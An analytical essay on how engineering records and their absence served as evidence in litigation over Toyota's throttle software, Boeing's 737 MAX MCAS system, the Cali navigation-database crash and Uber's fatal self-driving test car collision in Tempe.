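Much of the plaintiffs' case was about paperwork. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) had published voluntary guidelines for car software since 1995, and later added rules for programming in C. In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), Koopman explained that Toyota did not have to use MISRA's guidelines but had to use something as rigorous, and that he could find nothing comparable. The table lists the main gaps that he and Barr reported.

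| Record | Its purpose | What the experts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for breaking a coding rule | Shows that the exception was deliberate | Toyota did not formally document exceptions |
| Peer reviews | A second person looks for mistakes | No written evidence of any, only informal meetings and looks at some of the code |
| Bug tracking | Shows which faults are known and which are fixed | No system |
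| Failure analysis | Finds single points of failure, where one fault can make the whole system unsafe | Incomplete, with single points of failure left in the design |
| Review of the monitor chip's code | Checks the last line of defence | None, because Toyota never received the code from its supplier |
| Error log in the car | Preserves traces of a malfunction | Restarting the car erased them |

Barr found 81,514 places where the code broke MISRA's C rules, the figure most likely to impress a jury. NASA had checked only 35 of the rules and found 7,134 violations. These totals largely count missing explanations, not bugs, because MISRA lets a programmer break a rule if she writes down why it is safe. Koopman said that a company that did this every time would have a count of zero. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers nevertheless referred to "81,000 plus defects" in front of the jury, and Koopman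 didn't correct him.

Koopman estimated the number of bugs from the number of violations, using a ratio from a paper by a Toyota employee named Kawana. The paper suggested that every 30 violations came with an average of one major bug and three minor ones. For 81,514 violations, that gives about 2,717 major bugs. Koopman conceded that this was not an exact count, "but it is not ten".

Koopman summed up the standard for records as "if it is not written down, it did not happen". He cared about records mainly because nobody can test a car long enough to find its rarest faults. He put Toyota's testing at about a million hours. If one year's production is about 400,000 Camrys, and each is driven an hour a day, their owners will drive them about 145 million hours a year and meet faults that the testers never saw. A company therefore has to depend on careful engineering, which outsiders can check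 only if the engineers recorded it.

The missing records don't prove that Toyota never reviewed the code. Satoshi Ishii, a Toyota witness, testified that staff sometimes looked it over, and an undocumented review can still catch a mistake. But without records, Toyota could offer the jurors only Ishii's testimony that these reviews took place. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(7), which covers missing entries in a regularly kept log, doesn't quite fit because Toyota had no log to search. The experts had to use industry guidelines to show that a careful company would have kept one.

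### From missing records to reckless disregard

The plaintiffs also had a few documents recording what Toyota's staff thought. Safety Research & Strategies quotes two that Barr read to the jury. In one, from October 2007, a Toyota programmer called the engine software "spaghetti-like", meaning hard to follow. In the other, an email from September 2007, an employee wrote that technology such as failsafes was not part of the engineering division's "DNA", and that carrying on in the same way would not be good. Koopman showed the jury a 2007 chart of software checks on which someone at Toyota had marked several steps "no knowledge at Toyota".

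These are damaging, but they are weak evidence of what anyone knew when designing Bookout's car, because they date from two years after Toyota built it, and one is from after the crash. Parrish was stricter about timing when the plaintiffs wanted to use a draft of a later safety standard, which she would allow only if they showed that Toyota knew of the draft in 2005. They said they had a Japanese document proving this, then decided the point was not worth the delay. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Morning Trial Proceedings* (2013) shows that she also planned to delete outsiders' statements from Toyota's emails unless the plaintiffs found a separate hearsay exception for each. A customer's complaint does not become Toyota's own statement when an employee forwards it.

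Causation was harder to prove. Barr conceded on his slides that he could not identify the specific defects with complete certainty, and blamed this on the missing error log. He instead reasoned by elimination. The car should have stopped sooner if the throttle was closed, there was testimony that Bookout had been alert and braking, and inspectors found neither a trapped floor mat nor a mechanical fault. He concluded that the death of Task X was more likely than not the cause, which is the standard of proof in a civil claim. On cross-examination, Koopman said he had no opinion on what had caused the crash.

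Toyota's lawyer named twelve people who had examined the Camry and suggested that they had found nothing wrong with its engine or brakes. The plaintiffs argued that this was what one would expect if the fault lay in software that left no trace. Their argument is logically sound, but it would apply equally well to a car whose software had worked perfectly. The skid marks helped the plaintiffs address this weakness, and their lawyer, Graham Esdale, later said the marks were partly responsible for the verdict.

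A federal judge was more demanding in a related case about another 2005 Camry. According to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013), he excluded testimony about a "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested for it but did not. He admitted many of the other expert opinions at least in part.

On October 24, 2013, the Oklahoma jurors awarded Bookout and Schwarz's family $1.5 million each. On the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for Bookout, they found for her on product liability but for Toyota on a separate claim of deceit. They also found clear and convincing evidence that Toyota had acted in reckless disregard of her rights, but not that it had acted intentionally and with malice. They made the same two findings on the court's form for Schwarz's family.

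Missing records could support a finding of recklessness under Oklahoma's standard jury instruction, which treats a defendant as reckless if it was aware of, or did not care about, a substantial and unnecessary risk of serious injury. The absence of reviews can hardly prove that Toyota knew about the danger in Task X, since engineers who don't look for a fault are unlikely to find it, but it is much better evidence that Toyota did not care. The missing records would probably count for less under California's test of conscious disregard, which requires knowledge of the risk.

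The finding made punitive damages possible, though Oklahoma law would have limited them to $3 million, according to the Portland Press Herald. Toyota settled on confidential terms the next day, before the jurors could decide on an amount, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3M Verdict* (2013). No appeal court therefore ruled on the plaintiffs' theory. A few weeks earlier, a California jury had cleared Toyota over a death in a 2006 Camry, but Barr wrote that the Oklahoma jury was the first to hear expert opinions about defects in Toyota's software.

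### The NASA study

The best evidence for Toyota was a government study that Congress had requested. In February 2011, after ten months of work with NASA engineers, the Transportation Department concluded that unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas had no electronic cause. Toyota said it hoped this would "put to rest unsupported speculation" about its throttle systems (Associated Press, 2011). Reports of unintended acceleration were rare, at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

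NASA's wording was more cautious than the department's. In a passage that Koopman read to the jury, NASA's engineers wrote that failing to find proof of an electronic cause did not mean that one could not occur. They had also depended on Toyota for information. Barr told the jury that Toyota had led NASA to believe that the main processor's memory had hardware to detect and correct errors, which the 2005 Camry lacked. Toyota had said that one area of working memory was 41 percent used, but Barr calculated 94 percent in the worst case. NASA never received the monitor chip's code.

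If Barr was right, the study is weak evidence that the 2005 Camry's software was safe. But the experts in his tests shut down the tasks deliberately, so the results show what a Camry does when Task X stops running but not how often that happens on the road.

### The 2014 criminal agreement

Five months after the verdict, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a federal criminal case. Prosecutors charged the company with wire fraud for misleading the public about floor mats that could trap the accelerator and pedals that could stick. The case was not about software, though people often treat it as confirmation of *Bookout*. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors promised to drop the charge if Toyota kept to the terms for three years, including oversight by an independent monitor.

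Toyota admitted to a statement of facts drawn largely from its internal records. In 2009 it had assured customers that a limited recall had dealt with the root cause. Its own tests had just ranked the Corolla, which it had not recalled, among its worst cars for trapped pedals. It had also redesigned the sticking pedal, then cancelled the change in the United States. Managers gave oral instructions not to put the cancellation in writing, so that regulators would not learn of the problem. One employee warned that someone would go to jail if the lies continued.

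The pedal case offers far stronger evidence of a guilty state of mind than anything in *Bookout*, because someone ordered staff not to create a record and enough other records survived for prosecutors to show why. A missing peer review may mean only that busy engineers never held one.

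## Aviation software: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Cali navigation database

Boeing's engineers left far more records of how they had checked their software than Toyota's did. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. Boeing staff had discussed most of the relevant dangers in writing years earlier. Prosecutors, shareholders and bereaved families later relied on Boeing's documents in separate cases, with very different results.

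### How MCAS worked

In 2011, Boeing responded to a more fuel-efficient Airbus by putting larger engines on its existing 737. The 737 sits low on the ground, so the engines had to go further forward and higher, which changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it gets too large, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. In one test manoeuvre, a fast, steep turn, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled back, but federal rules require a smooth feel. To fix this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

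The fullest account of MCAS is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others.

When a sensor on the fuselage showed a high angle of attack, MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between left and right. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. The pilots could stop it with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, if they worked out what was happening.

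The original MCAS worked only at high speed, needed both a high g-force and a high angle of attack, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the plane handled badly near a stall at low speed. On March 30, 2016, a year before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. This version no longer needed a high g-force, so one false angle-of-attack reading could activate it.

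The Indonesian airliner, operated by Lion Air, had the same fault on the flight before it crashed. A third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was wrong, and the crew used the switches and landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. On the next flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea.

Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power. Pilots could also override it by pulling back on the column. Like the better watchdog in Toyota's Prius, it was evidence that a safer design was practical.

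### The hazard rating and the slow pilot

Aircraft makers rate possible failures by how bad the consequences would be. The FAA's ratings include minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic failure would cause multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the plane. Under FAA guidance, no single broken part should be able to cause one. Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation of MCAS as catastrophic. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that this was why Boeing's engineers let MCAS depend on a single sensor.

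The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would treat an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and respond within four seconds. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that this assumption let Boeing use a less critical rating and avoid more complex safety assessments. FAA guidance contained the same assumption, but an international panel of regulators later found no studies to support it.

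Boeing had some evidence that four seconds was optimistic. In a November 2012 email, an engineer described flight simulator tests in which one pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether to rate the failure as hazardous, or to assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough" and rate it as catastrophic. Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six versions of an internal engineering document. It kept the hazardous rating for that test, on the basis that pilots would be trained to recognise the fault and would work as a team.

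These papers are strong evidence that Boeing knew a slow reaction could destroy the plane, but weaker evidence of conscious disregard, because one slow pilot doesn't show how common slow reactions are, and Boeing was using the regulator's figure. However, the simulator tests were easier than a real failure, because a broken sensor sets off several alarms at once. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had not evaluated how those alarms together would affect a crew.

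Other engineers rightly asked about sensor failures but received poor answers. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS undoing his adjustments, another asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A few days later, someone else wrote that the repeated activation was probably not a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim.

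Participants at a June 22 meeting decided that no redesign was needed. Boeing later told the FAA that the reasons were recorded in an email summarising the meeting but not in the formal certification records. The email gives Boeing some evidence of good faith, since its staff had considered the problem and thought that pilots could handle it. It also proves that they had considered almost exactly the failure that later occurred. A jury might well find an engineer careless for wrongly believing that bad data will switch a system off, but that mistake isn't conscious disregard.

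### What Boeing told the FAA

In 2013, a group of Boeing employees met to decide how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, they worried that emphasising it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". One of the programme's main goals was to let pilots of older 737s move to the MAX without simulator training. The group agreed to use the name MCAS internally and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA approved the plan.

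Boeing has replied that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that Boeing had disclosed the system and that calling it part of Speed Trim was technically accurate. The committee objected to Boeing's reason for using that description, which it knew only from meeting minutes. It also could not easily tell whether Boeing's later silence about the test data and its removal of MCAS from training manuals were deliberate deception or poor judgement.

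The 2016 redesign made the omissions more serious. The table draws on findings by the committee and the inspector general, as reported by The Columbian and AIN.

| Information | Content | Did the FAA receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The redesign itself | MCAS was stronger and worked at low speed | Its test pilots knew, but key certification engineers and the official responsible for pilot training did not |
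| Revised hazard assessment (2016) | A reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic | No |
| Internal engineering document, six versions | The same ten-second finding | Boeing found no record of sending it |
| Analysis of sensor failure | Potentially catastrophic, but extremely remote | No, because Boeing considered it internal |
| Preliminary safety assessment | Did not describe the low-speed expansion | Boeing did not update it |
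| Formal safety assessments | Boeing's safety ratings | Yes, in November 2016 and January 2017 |

It is unclear whether any of these omissions broke a rule. FAA managers told the inspector general that manufacturers often submit safety assessments late. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". According to a later inspector general's report, also covered by The Columbian, the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes. Boeing had not identified MCAS as significant.

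Two Boeing managers approved the redesign at a meeting on the morning of March 30, 2016. At 11:16 a.m. that day, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. Both managers said that he should have been told, but they weren't certain that anyone had told him.

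### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. Because the charge was fraud, prosecutors did not have to prove that MCAS was defective. The charge listed two acts, both emails. In the first, dated January 17, 2017, an employee told the FAA to "Delete MCAS" from a report on pilot training, again on the grounds that MCAS operated far outside normal conditions. In the second, an employee sent the finished report to airlines.

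Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, as Toyota had. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families (JD Supra, 2021). Boeing also told the Justice Department that it was responsible for its employees' acts and that the agreed statement of facts was true. The agreement cleared Boeing's senior management.

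Two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing could not find records of its staff removing and refitting the panel at the factory. In May 2024, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an effective anti-fraud programme. According to JD Supra, this was because Boeing had not built anti-fraud controls into its quality and safety work.

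That July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge. Naoise Connolly Ryan and other relatives of the victims objected that the agreed facts left too much out. They filed a *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024), which reproduced all 55 agreed facts and added many more in red. They wanted the judge to consider this fuller account before deciding whether to accept the plea.

The judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal in December 2024 because he objected to its terms for choosing an independent monitor. In 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge under a deal that committed Boeing to about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. O'Connor disagreed that this served the public interest but dismissed the case that November, so Boeing has admitted facts amounting to a crime without being convicted of it. Victims' relatives asked a federal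 appeals court to intervene.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

Forkner was the only individual prosecutors charged. He initially faced six counts and went to trial on four, all for wire fraud and each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Prosecutors alleged that he learned in late 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speed and hid this from the FAA and two airlines to keep training costs down.

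The main evidence was a set of instant messages Forkner sent to his deputy, Patrik Gustavsson. In November 2016, he described MCAS apparently activating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote "Oh shocker alerT!" and added, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." In other messages he called airline officials idiots and compared FAA engineers at a presentation to "dogs watching TV".

The word "unknowingly" matters because, if Forkner had only just learned of the change, his March request to the FAA was an honest mistake. Gustavsson replied that it wasn't a lie because no one had told them. The messages therefore could not prove fraud without evidence of what Forkner believed afterwards, when he kept telling the FAA that MCAS should be left out of the manuals.

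The defence argued that Forkner had seen a fault in the simulator. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* recounts the testimony of the defence's only witness, Barry St. Germain, a Boeing test pilot and engineer. St. Germain said he had investigated a simulator malfunction that Forkner reported at the time, and had it fixed. He also said MCAS could not have activated in the flight condition the simulator was reproducing.

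David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, was the prosecution's key witness on this point. He testified that Forkner had phoned him after the simulator session to ask whether MCAS now worked at low speed, and that he had confirmed it did. If the jurors had believed this, the case against Forkner would have been strong. But the defence pointed out that there was no email, text or memo about the call. It also showed that Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group a document that still described the old version of MCAS.

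Stacey Klein, Forkner's counterpart at the FAA, testified that he had lied to her. Forkner did not testify. On March 23, 2022, the jurors acquitted him on all counts after deliberating for less than two hours, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. One juror saw the affair as more of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", FLYING reported.

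Forkner's messages are hard to reconcile fully with the simulator explanation, because he wrote as if he thought the change was real. But he had also filed a malfunction report at the time, and this formal record supported the defence. Because the prosecution had to prove Forkner's knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, missing records weakened its case, whereas they had hurt the manufacturer in Toyota's. Boeing's failure to update its engineering document would look careless in a product liability case, but here it was some of the best evidence in his favour.

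### Why the evidence worked against Boeing but not Forkner

The simplest reason is that Boeing admitted the allegations, so nobody had to prove them. A large manufacturer has reasons to settle a criminal charge even when the evidence is contestable, such as protecting its government contracts and avoiding years of uncertainty. Forkner faced prison and chose to make the prosecutors prove what he knew. Boeing's admission didn't bind him, because a company can't confess on behalf of a former employee.

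The two defendants also knew different things. Boeing's engineers and managers knew that MCAS had changed, so for most legal purposes the company knew too, and the "Delete MCAS" email was misleading when Boeing sent it, whatever its author believed. The employees' knowledge would be enough to show that the company knew in many failure-to-warn claims. Fraud is harder to prove because it requires an intent to deceive, and it is doubtful whether prosecutors can establish that intent by combining one employee's knowledge with another's innocent statement.

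They did not need to do so in Boeing's case, because the agreed facts stated that two of its technical pilots had themselves learned of the change and concealed it. A jury later acquitted one of those pilots. The acquittal is compatible with Boeing's admission, because it means only that the jurors had a reasonable doubt. Seven months after presiding over the trial, O'Connor ruled that the dead passengers were victims of Boeing's crime, finding that they would not have died without the company's conspiracy.

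### The shareholders' case and the missing minutes

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated. This was a derivative suit, brought on the company's behalf to recover the money the crashes had cost it. The shareholders alleged that the directors acted in bad faith by making no real effort to oversee aircraft safety. Such claims rarely succeed, because directors who set up a reasonable oversight system are not liable merely because it failed.

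Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records before they sue, and the shareholders who brought *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) had obtained many. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn relied heavily on what was missing from the board's papers. The board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly set aside time to discuss it, and had no procedure requiring managers to report safety problems. Because Boeing had handed over the board's formal papers, Zurn inferred that safety discussions missing from them had not taken place.

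Inferring that a discussion never happened because Boeing's board minutes don't record it resembles Koopman's rule in the Toyota trial that anything unwritten didn't happen, but the inference is stronger here. Boards routinely keep minutes, so a discussion missing from them is better evidence than a missing review record at a company that never documented its reviews. The shareholders also didn't have to prove that any director knew about MCAS, because their complaint was about how little the directors had arranged to learn.

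Zurn let the main claim against the directors proceed. At that stage she had to assume the shareholders' allegations were true, and they were never tested at trial. The parties settled for $237.5 million, paid by insurers, and the directors did not admit wrongdoing.

### Accepting liability to the victims' families

The families' own suits were ordinary product liability and wrongful death cases. Boeing settled most of the claims over the Indonesian crash. In November 2021 it reached an agreement with the families suing in Chicago over the Ethiopian crash. Boeing accepted that it had produced a plane with an unsafe condition that caused the families' losses, and it did not blame the pilots. The families could seek full compensation in Illinois, where awards are likely to be higher than in many of their home countries. In return, they gave up punitive damages.

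The agreement made Boeing's documents much less important legally, because the only remaining question was how much each family had lost. The ten-second finding and Forkner's messages had no bearing on that, so they were no longer relevant evidence, and the families had little basis for demanding more internal records or questioning executives about them. Boeing had admitted that the plane was unsafe, which is enough for strict liability, but it had not admitted in those suits that anyone had known this.

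The families gave up a claim for punitive damages that they might have lost anyway, because Boeing designed the MAX in Washington State, which generally forbids such damages. Congress had already published many of the worst documents, but it could not award damages, and the agreement meant that no civil jury would decide whether Boeing had consciously disregarded the danger. In November 2025, in the first of these cases to reach a verdict, jurors decided only how much Boeing should pay. They awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant who died in Ethiopia.

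### The Cali navigation database

An earlier crash led to a dispute over data rather than control software. On December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali, Colombia. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their paper chart identified by the letter R. One of them typed R into the flight management computer and chose the first beacon on the list, which was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. The autopilot turned the plane east, and it hit a mountain, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

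Jeppesen had supplied both the chart and the navigation data, and Honeywell had made the computer. The Rozo and Romeo beacons both used the letter R. The database assigned it to Romeo, so a pilot had to type Rozo's name in full to find it there. Colombian investigators mainly blamed the crew, who had continued the approach after losing track of their position, but listed the mismatch between the chart and the computer as a contributing factor.

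The passengers' families sued American Airlines. An international treaty limited their damages unless the airline was guilty of wilful misconduct, so the pilots' state of mind mattered. A federal judge in Florida found wilful misconduct without a trial. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 1999 because the families had to show that the pilots actually knew they were creating a danger, and a jury could reasonably conclude that they did not. The cockpit recording showed that the two pilots were confused, which is good evidence that they were careless but not necessarily that they knew of the danger.

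American settled many of the claims, then sought contribution from Jeppesen and Honeywell, meaning a share of the settlement costs. It admitted some responsibility for the crash, as Boeing later did in the 737 MAX litigation, but used the trial to examine what other companies had known. American argued that Jeppesen and Honeywell knew the database could identify a beacon differently from the chart and had failed to warn pilots properly. Both companies denied legal responsibility.

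American didn't need an incriminating email to show that Jeppesen could have foreseen the confusion, because the company had published the chart with one identifier and supplied the database with another. This mismatch didn't show whether anyone at Jeppesen had considered what a busy pilot would do on finding the wrong beacon at the top of the list, but American didn't have to prove that anyone had consciously accepted that risk.

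In June 2000, a federal jury in Miami put 75 percent of the fault on American, 17 percent on Jeppesen and 8 percent on Honeywell. The jurors evidently thought that the pilots' mistakes mattered most but did not excuse the companies whose products had made one of those mistakes easy to make.

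## The Uber test car death in Tempe

Uber relied on the employees behind the wheel of its self-driving test cars to correct the software's mistakes within seconds, much as Boeing relied on pilots. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her family less than two weeks later, so no civil court tested the company's records. Prosecutors charged only the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez.

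The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It draws heavily on data and documents that Uber handed over.

### How the software lost track of Herzberg

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, including cameras, radars and a lidar (a laser scanner) on the roof. It was travelling at about 44 miles per hour on a mapped test route. Uber's operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which the system was designed to work, included night driving and speeds of up to 45 miles per hour. Uber therefore could not have argued that the car was operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

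The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal for that label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its positions from before the change.

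| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
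| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, before sounding an alert and planning a gradual slowdown. Vasquez grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

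The system logged no faults during the trip. A plaintiff would have had little need to search for a hidden bug, as Bookout's experts did in the Toyota case, because the car had operated as its designers had programmed it to.

### Uber's reasons for its design choices

Uber's software could identify pedestrians away from a crossing, but it never assigned them the goal of crossing the road. It never consistently labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, though if it had, it might have predicted from her movement that she would cross. The NTSB did not record why the software omitted this goal, or why it discarded an object's history when the label changed.

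Uber knew that people jaywalk. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The training records would have helped both sides in a lawsuit, because they prove that Uber foresaw the danger but also show that it had assigned operators to deal with it.

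According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said it used the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. This is plausible, since a car that brakes hard for nothing is likely to be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not report how many of these followed a false alarm.

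Under a related rule, which is harder to defend, the system would not brake hard to soften a collision if the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent it. The only separate reason Uber gave was that it expected the operator to step in. Still, the delay and this rule probably mattered less than their notoriety suggests. The software had already wasted more than four seconds when the delay began, and Uber also limited how abruptly the car could start braking. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that, within that limit, braking immediately instead of delaying would have cut the impact speed only to the low 30s mph.

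The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Both companies said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, replicated the crash with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either avoided it or slowed down significantly.

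Finally, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee watched the road while a second noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. It told investigators that one person could now do both jobs, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. A plaintiff's lawyer would quote the second reason, because it sounds like Uber traded safety for faster testing.

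The NTSB attributed all these reasons to Uber's statements to its investigators, and quoted no design rationale that the company's engineers had written before the crash. The reasons may well be true, but a jury would have given more weight to a 2017 memo stating them. Each choice is also easier to defend alone than in combination. Uber could reasonably delay braking and switch off Volvo's system if an attentive person was ready to brake, but it then removed the colleague who might have kept that person attentive.

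### The safety records

Uber had written rules for operators but had written little about how it managed safety. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* found that the self-driving division had a technical safety team but no formal safety plan, no safety manager and no separate team for road-test safety. The head of operations was supposed to do the safety manager's job but had no experience in safety management. Investigators instead found a list of company values, including "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter", which would have sounded very bad to a jury.

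Uber replied that its policies and engineering practices could together count as a safety plan, according to techyes' *Uber self driving crash death reason ntsb dcouments* (2019). No federal rule required Uber to have such a plan, and Arizona also required very little. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's oversight committee for self-driving cars had met only twice.

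Uber's rules for operators were sensible. Operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and could not use a phone, and posters near their lounge repeated the phone ban. Vasquez had signed a general agreement to follow company policy, but Uber had no record of her acknowledging the phone rule specifically.

Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, and Uber told investigators that managers spot-checked the videos at random, but it could not document how often. It admitted that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos before the crash. Uber recorded a check only when it found a violation, which was a bad practice because it left no evidence of the other checks managers made.

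Those records showed that 18 operators had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal. The company could present this as enforcement, but the records also prove that it knew operators were using phones. For roughly the last five months of that period, Uber was first switching to one operator per car and then relying on that arrangement.

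### Robbie Miller's warning

On March 13, five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller sent Uber an 890-word email about the test programme. Gizmodo Australia reports that it went to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving division; Jon Thomason, its vice president of software; and five other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news outlet, published the email that December.

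Miller wrote that test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. He added that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, that several operators did not seem properly vetted or trained, and that repeated infractions rarely got anyone fired (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). According to Smart Cities Dive, he claimed that operators had to take over every one to three miles. He also proposed putting the second operator back (Leftlane News, 2018, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*).

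One complaint was about how Uber handled earlier warnings. In November 2017, a test car nearly caused a crash. Miller wrote a report and urged colleagues to investigate, but someone told him that "incidents like that happen all of the time", according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures*.

Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with the record of 37 crashes and incidents. The record averages about two a month over a year and a half, whereas damage every other day would mean about 14 in February alone. It covers only cars that were driving themselves, and in 33 of the cases another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may have been counting manual driving and minor scrapes too. Uber's lawyers would have used the discrepancy to attack him and pointed out that he was about to leave for another job. Even if his figures are wrong, the email is valuable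 as evidence mainly because it shows that the head of the division received a written warning about poorly supervised operators, and a request to restore the second operator, while there was still time to act.

After the email became public, Uber said its internal safety review had covered the same information. Uber did not say what, if anything, the recipients did in the five days before the crash.

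### The prosecutor's letter and the case against Vasquez

In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's Office decided not to charge Uber. It had taken the case because of a possible conflict of interest in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe. In a letter quoted in WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019), the office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and recommended that an expert work out what the driver would or should have seen that night.

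The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told NPR that the letter did not exonerate Uber and might reveal little about developers' liability in future crashes. He was right to be cautious, because a company can be negligent without committing a crime. The letter also came eight months before the NTSB's final report.

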